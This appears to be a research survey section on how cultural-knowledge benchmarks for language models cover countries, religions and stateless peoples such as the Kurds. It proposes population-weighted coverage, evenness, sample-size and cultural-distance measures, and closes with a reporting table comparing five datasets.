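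A national answer key can hide a model's regional bias as well as penalise correct answers. Madhusudan and colleagues gave eight models 79 multiple-choice questions about India without naming a region. With no preference, the models would have chosen each region's answers about 20 per cent of the time. They chose Central India's answers 25 to 29 per cent of the time and North India's 22 to 26 per cent. If the people who wrote a national key came mainly from these two regions, the models' default answers would often match it, and the models would score high on "India".

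Treating a country as a single cultural group is safer for some countries than for others. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) separates countries with one main culture from countries with several, and supports the division with the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. This probability is about 1 per cent in Japan, 16 per cent in Greece and 66 per cent in Peru. Customs can still vary within a country where it is low. *Zōni*, the soup that Japanese families eat at New Year, usually has round rice cakes in the west of the country and square ones in the east.

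### Groups without a score

If a dataset leaves out a group on which a model does poorly, the results can't show that weakness, and readers may assume that the overall score applies to that group too. Leaving out such a group also raises the average score without improving the model. In the invented example, model A would score 83 per cent instead of 79 without the questions about Laos.

The main INCLUDE test of 2024 had no indigenous language of sub-Saharan Africa, so it could not reveal a weakness there. INCLUDE-2.0 has 32 African languages. In it, Romanou and colleagues looked for questions about regional facts on which the models as a group did no better than guessing, both in the original language and in English. These made up 13.6 per cent of all questions about regional facts. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares.

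Some of these failures may come from faulty questions, because a wrong official answer would also make nearly every model fail in both languages. But faulty questions probably do not explain the whole result, since models have less text to learn from in most of these languages.

### Religions

Few researchers use religion to define the groups they study. Of the papers surveyed in *CultureMINE*, 73 per cent use language as the main stand-in for culture, 22 per cent use a country or region, and 5 per cent use something else.

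Adding more countries would not solve this. In Egypt, Muslims who fast during Ramadan don't eat or drink from dawn to sunset, while Coptic Christians fast mainly by giving up meat, dairy and other animal products, often for weeks. A question about how Egyptians fast would probably have only the Muslim answer in its key. Roughly a tenth of Egyptians are Christians, so the Coptic answer would almost never pass CulturalBench's voting rule. The test would then have a score for Egypt but no separate score for Copts.

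Counting religions has the opposite weakness, because people of the same faith can have different customs in Indonesia and Morocco. Tests of a single religion can also leave out its minorities. IslamTrust, a test described in *JaleesBench* (2026), scores models against principles that Sunni Muslims agree on. The best model's answers matched these principles 66.5 per cent of the time, but this score doesn't measure how well the model represents Shia Islam.

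Models may also leave religion out of their answers. According to *JaleesBench*, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions about everyday ethical decisions, on subjects such as grief, relationships and honesty, and found that they mentioned religion less often than surveyed people expected. They were more likely to mention it when answering abstract questions about existence than in practical personal situations. A test that labels people only by country could not detect this omission, because an answer without religion may still be acceptable to the country's majority. The study checked only whether models mentioned religion, not whether what they said was accurate. Its survey also needs a broader sample of faiths and cultures, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

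### Kurds and other peoples divided by borders

The Kurds live mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a study of language models and non-standard language, puts the number of Kurdish speakers at over 40 million, while *Challenges in Kurdish Text Processing* (2012) gave 20 to 30 million. Even the lower estimate exceeds the population of most countries, but a list of United Nations members does not include the Kurds.

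Adding up the scores for the four countries would not give a score for Kurds. Many Kurds in Turkey celebrate Newroz, the new year in March, but the usual answer for Turkey is 1 January. On a question about when families celebrate the new year, the Kurdish answer could therefore count as correct for Iran, where most people celebrate in March, but wrong for Turkey.

National tests can have the same gap. *Mizan* (2026) tests models' knowledge of Iraq in standard Arabic and Iraqi Arabic, and labels each Iraqi Arabic question by region. It has no Kurdish version, although Kurdish is one of Iraq's two official languages. It does cover the fact that Iraq has had nineteen governorates since 2025, when the Kurdish city of Halabja became the centre of a new one. A model can answer that question correctly in Arabic even if it can't answer in Kurdish.

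Including more languages does not necessarily help either. INCLUDE-2.0 covers 91 languages, among them Turkish and Persian, but not Kurdish. This may be partly because it relies on exams. *FLEURS-Kobani* (2026), which introduces a speech dataset for Northern Kurdish, notes that Turkey, Iran and Syria often restrict or prohibit teaching in that language. Where schools can't teach in Kurdish, there are few Kurdish exams to collect. Schools in Iraqi Kurdistan do teach in Kurdish, so suitable exams probably exist there, but INCLUDE-2.0 has no questions from Iraq.

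A count of ethnolinguistic groups based on language codes can be misleading. For example, ISO 639-3 has separate codes for Northern, Central and Southern Kurdish, so the Kurds could count as three groups.

*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a related problem in the uplands of China, Myanmar, Thailand and Laos, where the same people may have different official names on each side of a border. The Jingpo in China, for example, belong to a people known in Myanmar as the Kachin. A dataset could count this people twice and split their customs between two entries. The paper also distinguishes between describing such a connection correctly when asked and mentioning it in a general account of the people. If a model does only the first, a true-or-false test would overstate how well it represents them.

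Researchers can reduce this gap by adding peoples to a country list. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), a study of how models answer questions about human rights, added eleven stateless groups, including Kurds, Rohingya, Sahrawis and Basques, to the states in the United Nations General Assembly. It chose groups associated with movements for self-determination, so its list would still miss peoples without one.

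### When a sample is enough

No test can include every people, but a test can reveal a bias without doing so. If a model does much worse on questions about Ghana than on equally difficult questions about France, that is a problem even if the test has no questions about Togo.

A small sample of cultures can also predict results on a larger test. CARB covers only ten cultures, but Zhang and colleagues found it useful for choosing a reward model. They trained a language model with each of 17 reward models and tested the trained models on INCLUDE, BLEnD and another multilingual benchmark. The reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the trained models' results.

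Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms supports the same view. Across 150 combinations of behaviour and situation, all four models understated the differences between the 90 surveyed societies, on average by more than half. Most of the more than 25,000 respondents were students, but the societies' averages hardly changed when the researchers used only the students' answers. The result is so consistent that adding another 50 societies would probably not change it much.

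However, a sample is much better at showing that a bias exists than at ruling one out. If a model does badly on one group in ten, a random sample of 10 groups would miss all of those groups 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10), and a sample of 30 would miss them 4 per cent of the time.

These figures apply only if researchers choose groups at random, but most choose groups for which they can find data or people. The missing groups therefore tend to be the ones models have the least information about. In INCLUDE-2.0, model rankings in most languages were close to the overall ranking. The match was weakest in Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe, four of which are African. CARB covers no South Asian languages and no African language except Arabic, so its success on other benchmarks is weak evidence about these languages.

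A general result is also weak evidence about any group that the sample leaves out. In Eriksson and colleagues' study, the models' estimates for a typical scenario correlated with the survey across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. The models were often wrong about which societies were stricter, so enlarging the differences between societies would not be enough to correct the estimates for an untested one. A developer who wants to offer an assistant to Kurdish speakers still needs questions that Kurds have answered.

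How researchers choose countries can matter more than how many they include. NormAd covers 75 countries but none in West Africa. A sample of only 38 countries, two drawn at random from each of the 19 regions in Al Ghussin and colleagues' audit, would better support conclusions about the world as a whole.

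## How to measure coverage fairly

Researchers can separately measure four things that the number of countries in a dataset doesn't show: how many people live in those countries, how evenly the material is spread, whether there are enough questions for a reliable score, and how much the countries differ from one another. They can do this mostly with existing formulas from linguistics, ecology and psychology.

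### Counting countries or counting people

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, calculated how well language technology serves the speakers of the world's roughly 6,500 languages. They gave each language a weight based on its number of speakers and multiplied it by the quality of the technology in that language, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their formula becomes a measure of coverage if quality is replaced with 1 for every group in a dataset and 0 for every other group:

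coverage = sum of *n*ᵗ over the covered groups ÷ sum of *n*ᵗ over all groups

Here *n* is a group's population, and the researcher chooses *t* from 0 to 1. At *t* = 0, every group has a weight of 1, so the result is the share of groups covered. At *t* = 1, it is the share of people covered.

GeoMLAMA covers 5 of 195 countries, or 2.6 per cent, if every country counts equally (*t* = 0). If countries are weighted by population (*t* = 1), it covers 41 per cent, because its five countries have 3,377 million of the world's 8,232 million people. INED's *Projections by countries*, which reproduces United Nations figures, gives their 2025 populations as 1,464 million for India, 1,416 million for China, 347 million for the United States, 92 million for Iran and 58 million for Kenya.

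The next table compares GeoMLAMA with three imaginary datasets, using United Nations population estimates for 2023:

| Countries in the dataset | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoMLAMA's five | 2.6% | 14% | 41% |
| The 5 least populous | 2.6% | 0.07% | 0.001% |
| The 95 least populous | 49% | 16% | 3% |
| The 100 most populous | 51% | 84% | 97% |

Coverage scores can mislead at both extremes of *t*. At *t* = 1, a dataset could leave out nearly half the world's countries and still score 97 per cent. At *t* = 0, GeoMLAMA would score the same if it replaced its five countries with the Holy See, Tuvalu, Nauru, Palau and San Marino, which together have about 74,000 inhabitants.

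The choice of *t* also affects which gaps look most urgent. When Blasi and colleagues asked which languages most needed better technology, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish ranked high at *t* = 1, though technology already serves them fairly well. At intermediate values, large but poorly served languages such as Amharic, Yoruba and Kurdish ranked high. At values near 0, the languages of small communities, such as North Sami and Warlpiri, ranked high.

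Later studies use different values of *t*. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, uses *t* = 1 to measure the benefit to all speakers. *GlobalBench* (2023) reports results for both *t* = 0 and *t* = 1.

The fair value of *t* depends on the claim. *t* = 1 is the natural choice for a claim about how many people a test represents, but *t* = 0 is better for a claim about the variety of human customs, because a people of 50,000 can have as many customs of its own as a people of 50 million. Values in between are harder to justify. At *t* = 0.5, a country with 100 times the population of another gets ten times the weight, for no obvious reason. The simplest solution is to publish the results for both 0 and 1.

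The 41 per cent is the share of people who live in a covered country, which is much larger than the share whose own customs are in the dataset. India alone contributes 18 of the 41 points, although GeoMLAMA has a single answer key for the whole country.

Coverage can be weighted by population only if a dataset's makers publish a list of the countries it covers. NormBank covers 160 of 195 countries, which is 82 per cent at *t* = 0. At *t* = 1 its coverage could be anywhere from about 20 per cent, if the 35 missing countries were the most populous, to nearly 100 per cent, if they were the least populous. The true figure is probably near the top of this range, but we can't confirm that from the count alone.

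### The choice of denominator

All these percentages depend on the list of groups in the denominator. This matters most for peoples, because there is no agreed list of them. CultureAtlas's 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups amount to about a third of the codes in ISO 639-3, but 39 per cent of the 6,500 languages in Blasi and colleagues' estimate.

Neither figure is really correct, because the 2,557 include both extinct peoples and living peoples without a language code. The numerator and denominator have to come from the same list, and a count of living peoples has to exclude extinct ones.

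Checking names against a standard list can also change the numerator. In *A Measure for Transparent Comparison of Linguistic Diversity*, Samardžić, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) did this for the languages in the training data of mBERT, a model that Yin and colleagues tested with GeoMLAMA. The original description mentions 104 languages, but 97 remained after conversion to ISO 639-3 codes.

Coverage usually falls when the list of groups is more finely divided. GeoMLAMA covers India on a list of countries, but none of the Indian states on a list of regions. Researchers can always divide further, splitting states into districts, and districts by religion, caste or generation. So neither a low percentage on a very fine list nor a high percentage on a coarse one proves how good a dataset is.

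The effect of a finer list depends on *t*. If a list divides a people of *n* into *k* equal parts, their combined weight is

*k* × (*n*/*k*)ᵗ = *k*¹⁻ᵗ × *n*ᵗ

If the three Kurdish groups in ISO 639-3 were equally large, counting them separately would triple the Kurds' weight at *t* = 0, multiply it by 1.7 at *t* = 0.5, and leave it unchanged at *t* = 1.

At *t* = 0, therefore, subdividing the groups already in a dataset can raise its coverage. Fung and colleagues include the Han Chinese in CultureAtlas, along with two Han subgroups, the Yue (Cantonese) and the Hakka. At *t* = 1, a finer list of groups never raises coverage, and it lowers coverage whenever the dataset lacks one of the subgroups.

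This is a good reason to prefer *t* = 1 for peoples. The drawback is that population figures for peoples such as the Kurds are much less reliable than those for countries.

### The effective number of countries

Even a dataset that covers every country may have most of its material on a few of them. A simple measure of this is the effective number of countries, which ecologists also use for species:

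effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If two countries each have half the material, the result is 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 2. If one has 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, it is 1 ÷ (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 1.2, so the dataset is nearly as concentrated as one about a single country.

Fung and colleagues' counts of sentences about regions within each country are the only published figures for CultureAtlas that allow this calculation. The squared shares of the 107 listed countries add up to about 0.113, so the effective number of countries is about 9. This means the sentences are about as concentrated as if nine countries had equal shares and the other 98 had none.

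The United States accounts for more than 70 per cent of the sum of squares. Removing the United States would raise the effective number to 16, even though the dataset would be smaller and no other country would have more sentences. The effective number is therefore useful only alongside the total amount of material.

An effective number of 9 is more fairly compared with the figure for material in exact proportion to population than with 107. That figure is only about 14, because so many people live in India and China. The bigger problem with CultureAtlas is which countries it concentrates on. The United States has 28 per cent of the sentences but 4 per cent of the world's people.

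NormAd covers countries far more evenly. If each of its 75 countries has between 21 and 48 stories, its effective number of countries is at least 65.

*GlobalBench* and *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* measure evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if a technology works equally well in every language, and 1 if it supports only one. It is less suitable for coverage because it doesn't reflect how many groups a dataset covers. GeoMLAMA has the same number of questions for each of its five countries, so its coefficient would be 0, the same as for a dataset with equal material on all 195 countries. Their effective numbers of countries would be 5 and 195.

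### How many questions a group needs

A group can also be in a dataset without having enough questions for a meaningful score. The standard formula for the necessary number of questions is

*m* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

where *p* is the model's true accuracy, *e* is the acceptable error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. The worst case is an accuracy of 50 per cent. To estimate it within 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 questions. An accuracy of 90 per cent needs only 35 questions, but nobody knows the accuracy in advance.

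Ninety-six questions for each of CultureAtlas's 2,557 groups would be about 245,000 questions. The test has 10,000, or about 4 per group. These are the margins of error for the average group in several datasets, again for an accuracy of 50 per cent:

| Test | Average number of questions | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BLEnD, per place | 500 | ±4 |
| CultureAtlas, per country | 52 | ±14 |
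| CulturalBench, per country or region | 38 | ±16 |
| NormAd, per country | 35 | ±17 |
| GeoMLAMA, per country | 25 | ±20 |
| NormBank, per country (rough estimate) | 8 | ±35 |
| CultureAtlas, per ethnolinguistic group | 4 | ±49 |

With a margin of 49 points, a score of 50 per cent could reflect a true score anywhere from 1 to 99 per cent. The averages also understate the problem, because most of these datasets are uneven and a group with fewer statements than average has a wider margin. CultureAtlas's filters kept about 14 per cent of all sentences. At that rate, only about 28 of the 107 listed countries would have 96 or more statements about their regions, even before the data are split into training and test sets.

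The formula assumes that the questions are independent, so the table counts GeoMLAMA's 25 questions per country rather than their 125 wordings. Counting the wordings would give a misleadingly small margin of ±9 points.

Comparing two groups takes more questions than scoring one, because both scores have sampling error. To estimate the difference between two countries to within 10 percentage points, a test needs about 192 questions on each, and only BLEnD, of the datasets in the table, has that many. In a long list of countries, some scores will also be misleading by chance. With 193 countries and 95 per cent confidence, about ten of the true accuracies would lie outside their margins of error.

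Partial credit can combine this measure with population weighting. Blasi and colleagues' formula allows any value from 0 to 1, so a country with 25 of the 96 questions needed could count as 0.26 instead of 1. GeoMLAMA's coverage at *t* = 1 would then fall from 41 to about 11 per cent. But the target of 96 is a convention. A researcher who accepted an error of 20 points would need only 24 questions and could give GeoMLAMA full credit.

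A test doesn't need a separate score for each of the 2,557 groups. With 10,000 questions, it could have 96 for each of 104 groups, or more than 500 for each of the 19 world regions in Al Ghussin and colleagues' audit. The regional scores would be accurate to about 4 points, but they wouldn't measure results for any particular people. Test makers can still include small groups for variety, as long as they publish scores only for groups with enough questions.

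### Cultural distance

Five countries with nearly the same customs are a poorer sample than five very different ones, although all the measures so far could be the same for both. To compare countries in this respect, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed a formula that biologists use for the genetic difference between populations:

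distance = (*D*ₜₒₜₐₗ − *D*within) ÷ *D*ₜₒₜₐₗ

For a survey question, *D*within is the chance that two random people from the same country give different answers, and *D*ₜₒₜₐₗ is the same chance for two random people from the combined population of both countries. Suppose two-thirds of people say yes in one country and one-third in the other. Two people then disagree 44.4 per cent of the time if they come from the same country, and 50 per cent of the time if they are drawn from the combined population. The distance between the countries is (0.500 − 0.444) ÷ 0.500, or about 0.11. It would be 0 if the two countries answered alike, and 1 if everyone in one country said yes and everyone in the other said no.

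Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged this over many questions from the World Values Survey, with 170,247 participants in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014. These are some of the results:

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Australia | 0.035 | 0.131 |
| United Kingdom | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| New Zealand | 0.053 | 0.162 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
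| Iran | 0.150 | 0.125 |
| China | 0.150 | – |

GeoMLAMA's countries are a good choice by this measure. The measure has no data for Kenya, but China, India and Iran are all much further from the United States than the four English-speaking countries are. A dataset about the United States and those four English-speaking countries would also cover five countries, but it would be far less varied.

Distance from a single country is not enough to judge a whole sample. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are farther from each other (0.261) than from either of those countries. A fair measure would therefore average the distances between all pairs of countries in a dataset. *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World* uses only distance from the United States to judge the variety of samples in organisational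 research, which doesn't show how far the samples are from one another.

The same formula can show which countries are worth dividing into regions. Muthukrishna and colleagues report an average distance between regions of 0.11 in India, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. CANDLE has separate entries only for US states, so it divides the most uniform of the three countries but not India, the most varied.

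Cultural distance has serious limits as a measure for norm datasets. The survey behind it mainly covers values and beliefs, such as the importance of family or how often people attend religious services. Two countries could match on all of these and still differ in their rules about gifts or table manners. Eriksson and colleagues' survey of everyday norms would probably be a better basis.

The data also age. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* recalculates the distances with survey data up to the wave that began in 2017, but newer data still don't cover peoples whom no survey has sampled. Adding such a people could make a dataset much more varied, but this measure would not capture the gain.

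### Measures of linguistic diversity

Linguists face a similar problem when they choose languages for a test, and have better data to solve it. Samardžić and colleagues compare a dataset with a reference sample of 89 languages from around the world. They sort the languages in both by some feature, such as average word length, scale the two sets to the same size, and calculate how far they overlap:

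overlap = sum of the smaller values ÷ sum of the larger values

The formula works for countries too. Here is GeoMLAMA compared with the full list of 195 countries, sorted by the United Nations' continental regions:

| Region | Share of GeoMLAMA's countries | Share of all countries | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 20% | 28% | 20 | 28 |
| Americas | 20% | 18% | 18 | 20 |
| Asia | 60% | 25% | 25 | 60 |
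| Europe | 0% | 23% | 0 | 23 |
| Oceania | 0% | 7% | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 63 | 137 |

The overlap is 63 ÷ 137, or 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match. The rows also show what to add, which is the main advantage of this method. But the result depends on the categories, since "Asia" includes both Iran and Japan, and GeoMLAMA's overlap would be much lower with narrower regions.

Samardžić and colleagues found that more languages do not necessarily mean more diversity. The 11 languages in XCOPA, a reasoning test, scored higher than mBERT's 97 on all four of the study's measures, though by only 0.005 on one. XCOPA's languages were chosen for variety, while mBERT's came mainly from the largest editions of Wikipedia.

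*What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) examines 110 papers that describe their languages as typologically diverse, meaning that the languages differ in structure. These papers share no definition of the term, and many don't justify the claim. It proposes two measures that need no reference sample. One is the average grammatical distance between all pairs of languages in a test, on a scale where Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian and 0.69 from Japanese. The other is the share of known grammatical features for which the test includes every variant. Adding languages raises this share until a test has about 40, then has little effect, partly because researchers tend to add languages similar to those they already have.

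A lopsided choice of languages can also inflate scores. On one task in the XTREME-R benchmark, mBERT averaged 38.6 over 11 languages. The ten that rely strongly on suffixes averaged 41.1, and the other scored 13.5. When Ploeger and colleagues gave the two types equal weight, the average fell to 27.3. This drop rests on a single language, so it is weak evidence about that language's type, and equal weighting raised the score slightly on a few other tasks. But the example shows how an average can mostly reflect the kind of language that is easiest to find.

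*A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) offers two procedures for choosing a varied sample of languages. In its experiments, these gave a more realistic estimate of how well results generalise than choosing languages by convenience. The framework also works with other kinds of information, so researchers could in principle use it to choose countries by their customs.

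Similarity in grammar is a poor proxy for similarity in customs. Hindi and Urdu have almost the same grammar, but most Urdu speakers are Muslims and most Hindi speakers are Hindus, with different weddings, funerals and holidays. Norm researchers should therefore borrow the formulas but apply them to data on customs. BLEnD, which has answers to the same 500 questions from 16 places, would be a good start. The share of questions that people in two places answer differently is a simple measure of the distance between those places.

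### The objection that culture is not a list

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, doubt that better coverage can solve the underlying problem, which they see as treating culture as a fixed set of groups with facts attached. People create and change culture as they deal with one another, and the same person can belong to several groups at once. The paper surveys 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024. Limited coverage was the weakness researchers admitted most often, in 40 per cent of the papers, and about 36 per cent used nationality to define cultures.

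In one of their examples, two Latina high school students in rival gangs confront each other. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at, and Patricia tells her not to speak Spanish to her because Lupe's Spanish isn't good enough. Lupe uses Spanish to present herself as Mexican, and Patricia disputes her right to do so. A dataset could record that Mexican American students speak Spanish with each other, but this would leave out the dispute over who has the right to speak it.

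Zhou and colleagues also argue that collections drawn from texts about cultures, such as CANDLE and CultureAtlas, can only capture stereotypes, because they record what writers believe about a group. Those beliefs can be out of date. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that date from the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in health care or higher education. If Zhou and colleagues are right, a dataset that covers 2,557 groups may just contain stereotypes about more groups than one that covers 145.

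"Only" is too strong, since anyone can check a sentence about which side of the road people drive on in Barbados. But the warning applies well to statements about what a people is like or usually does, and none of the coverage measures would detect the problem.

Muthukrishna and colleagues' distances partly support the objection. A distance of 0.15 between the United States and China means that about 15 per cent of the variation in answers lies between the two countries and the rest is within them. Predictions of a person's values from nationality alone would therefore often be wrong. Many customs, however, differ much more sharply between countries. For example, nearly everyone drives on the left in Japan and on the right in China.

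This suggests a reply to the objection. A count of groups requires only that knowing someone's group helps to predict which answer is right, even if the groups change, vary internally or overlap. Knowing that someone is Kurdish plainly helps to predict the date of their new year. It may help much less with political opinions, so a dataset on such topics should record the range of answers within each group instead of a single one.

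Zhou and colleagues recommend treating much of this work as localisation, the adaptation of a product to particular users. Developers then have to state whom the product is for and what it does. A website that offers "Spanish" usually doesn't let users choose a regional variety, and Zhou and colleagues think it better to make such choices openly. Nationality may not be the most useful category. For a health chatbot, they suggest, differences in medical knowledge could matter more.

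Localisation also resolves much of the disagreement about which denominator to use. A company that offers an assistant in Iraq can list the communities it expects to serve, including Kurds, and check whether its test has enough questions on each, without needing a list of all the world's peoples. Developers of general-purpose assistants, whose users may come from anywhere, still need a worldwide list, however imperfect.

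### A reporting table

Six pieces of information would let readers calculate most of these measures themselves, or see why they can't. The makers of the five original datasets did not publish all of them, so some of these entries are estimates:

| | GeoMLAMA | NormsKB | NormBank | CANDLE | CultureAtlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference list | none; five chosen countries | none | 195 countries (United Nations) | 196 countries (GeoNames) | none named for countries; GeoNames for regions; ISO 639-3 for peoples |
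| Designed coverage | 5 countries | whichever cultures appear in 13 sources | 195 countries | 196 countries, US states, 14 religions | "all countries worldwide" |
| Mention count | 5 countries | 5 countries, 10 peoples | 160 countries, 551 peoples | 176 countries, 145 peoples | 193 countries, 2,557 peoples |
| Items per group | 25 questions per country | at most about 250 norms per country | fewer than 80 norms per country | about 2,700 assertions per country | about 52 test statements per country, 4 per people |
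| Annotator origin | the five countries | GPT-3 wrote the norms; people familiar with the cultures judged a small sample | United States | crowdworkers, probably mostly in the United States and India, rated a sample | Wikipedia editors wrote the sentences; five judges familiar with the United States, China, Korea and India checked a sample |
| Source language | English, translated into four languages | about 80% Chinese, the rest mostly English | English | English | English and other languages, translated into English |
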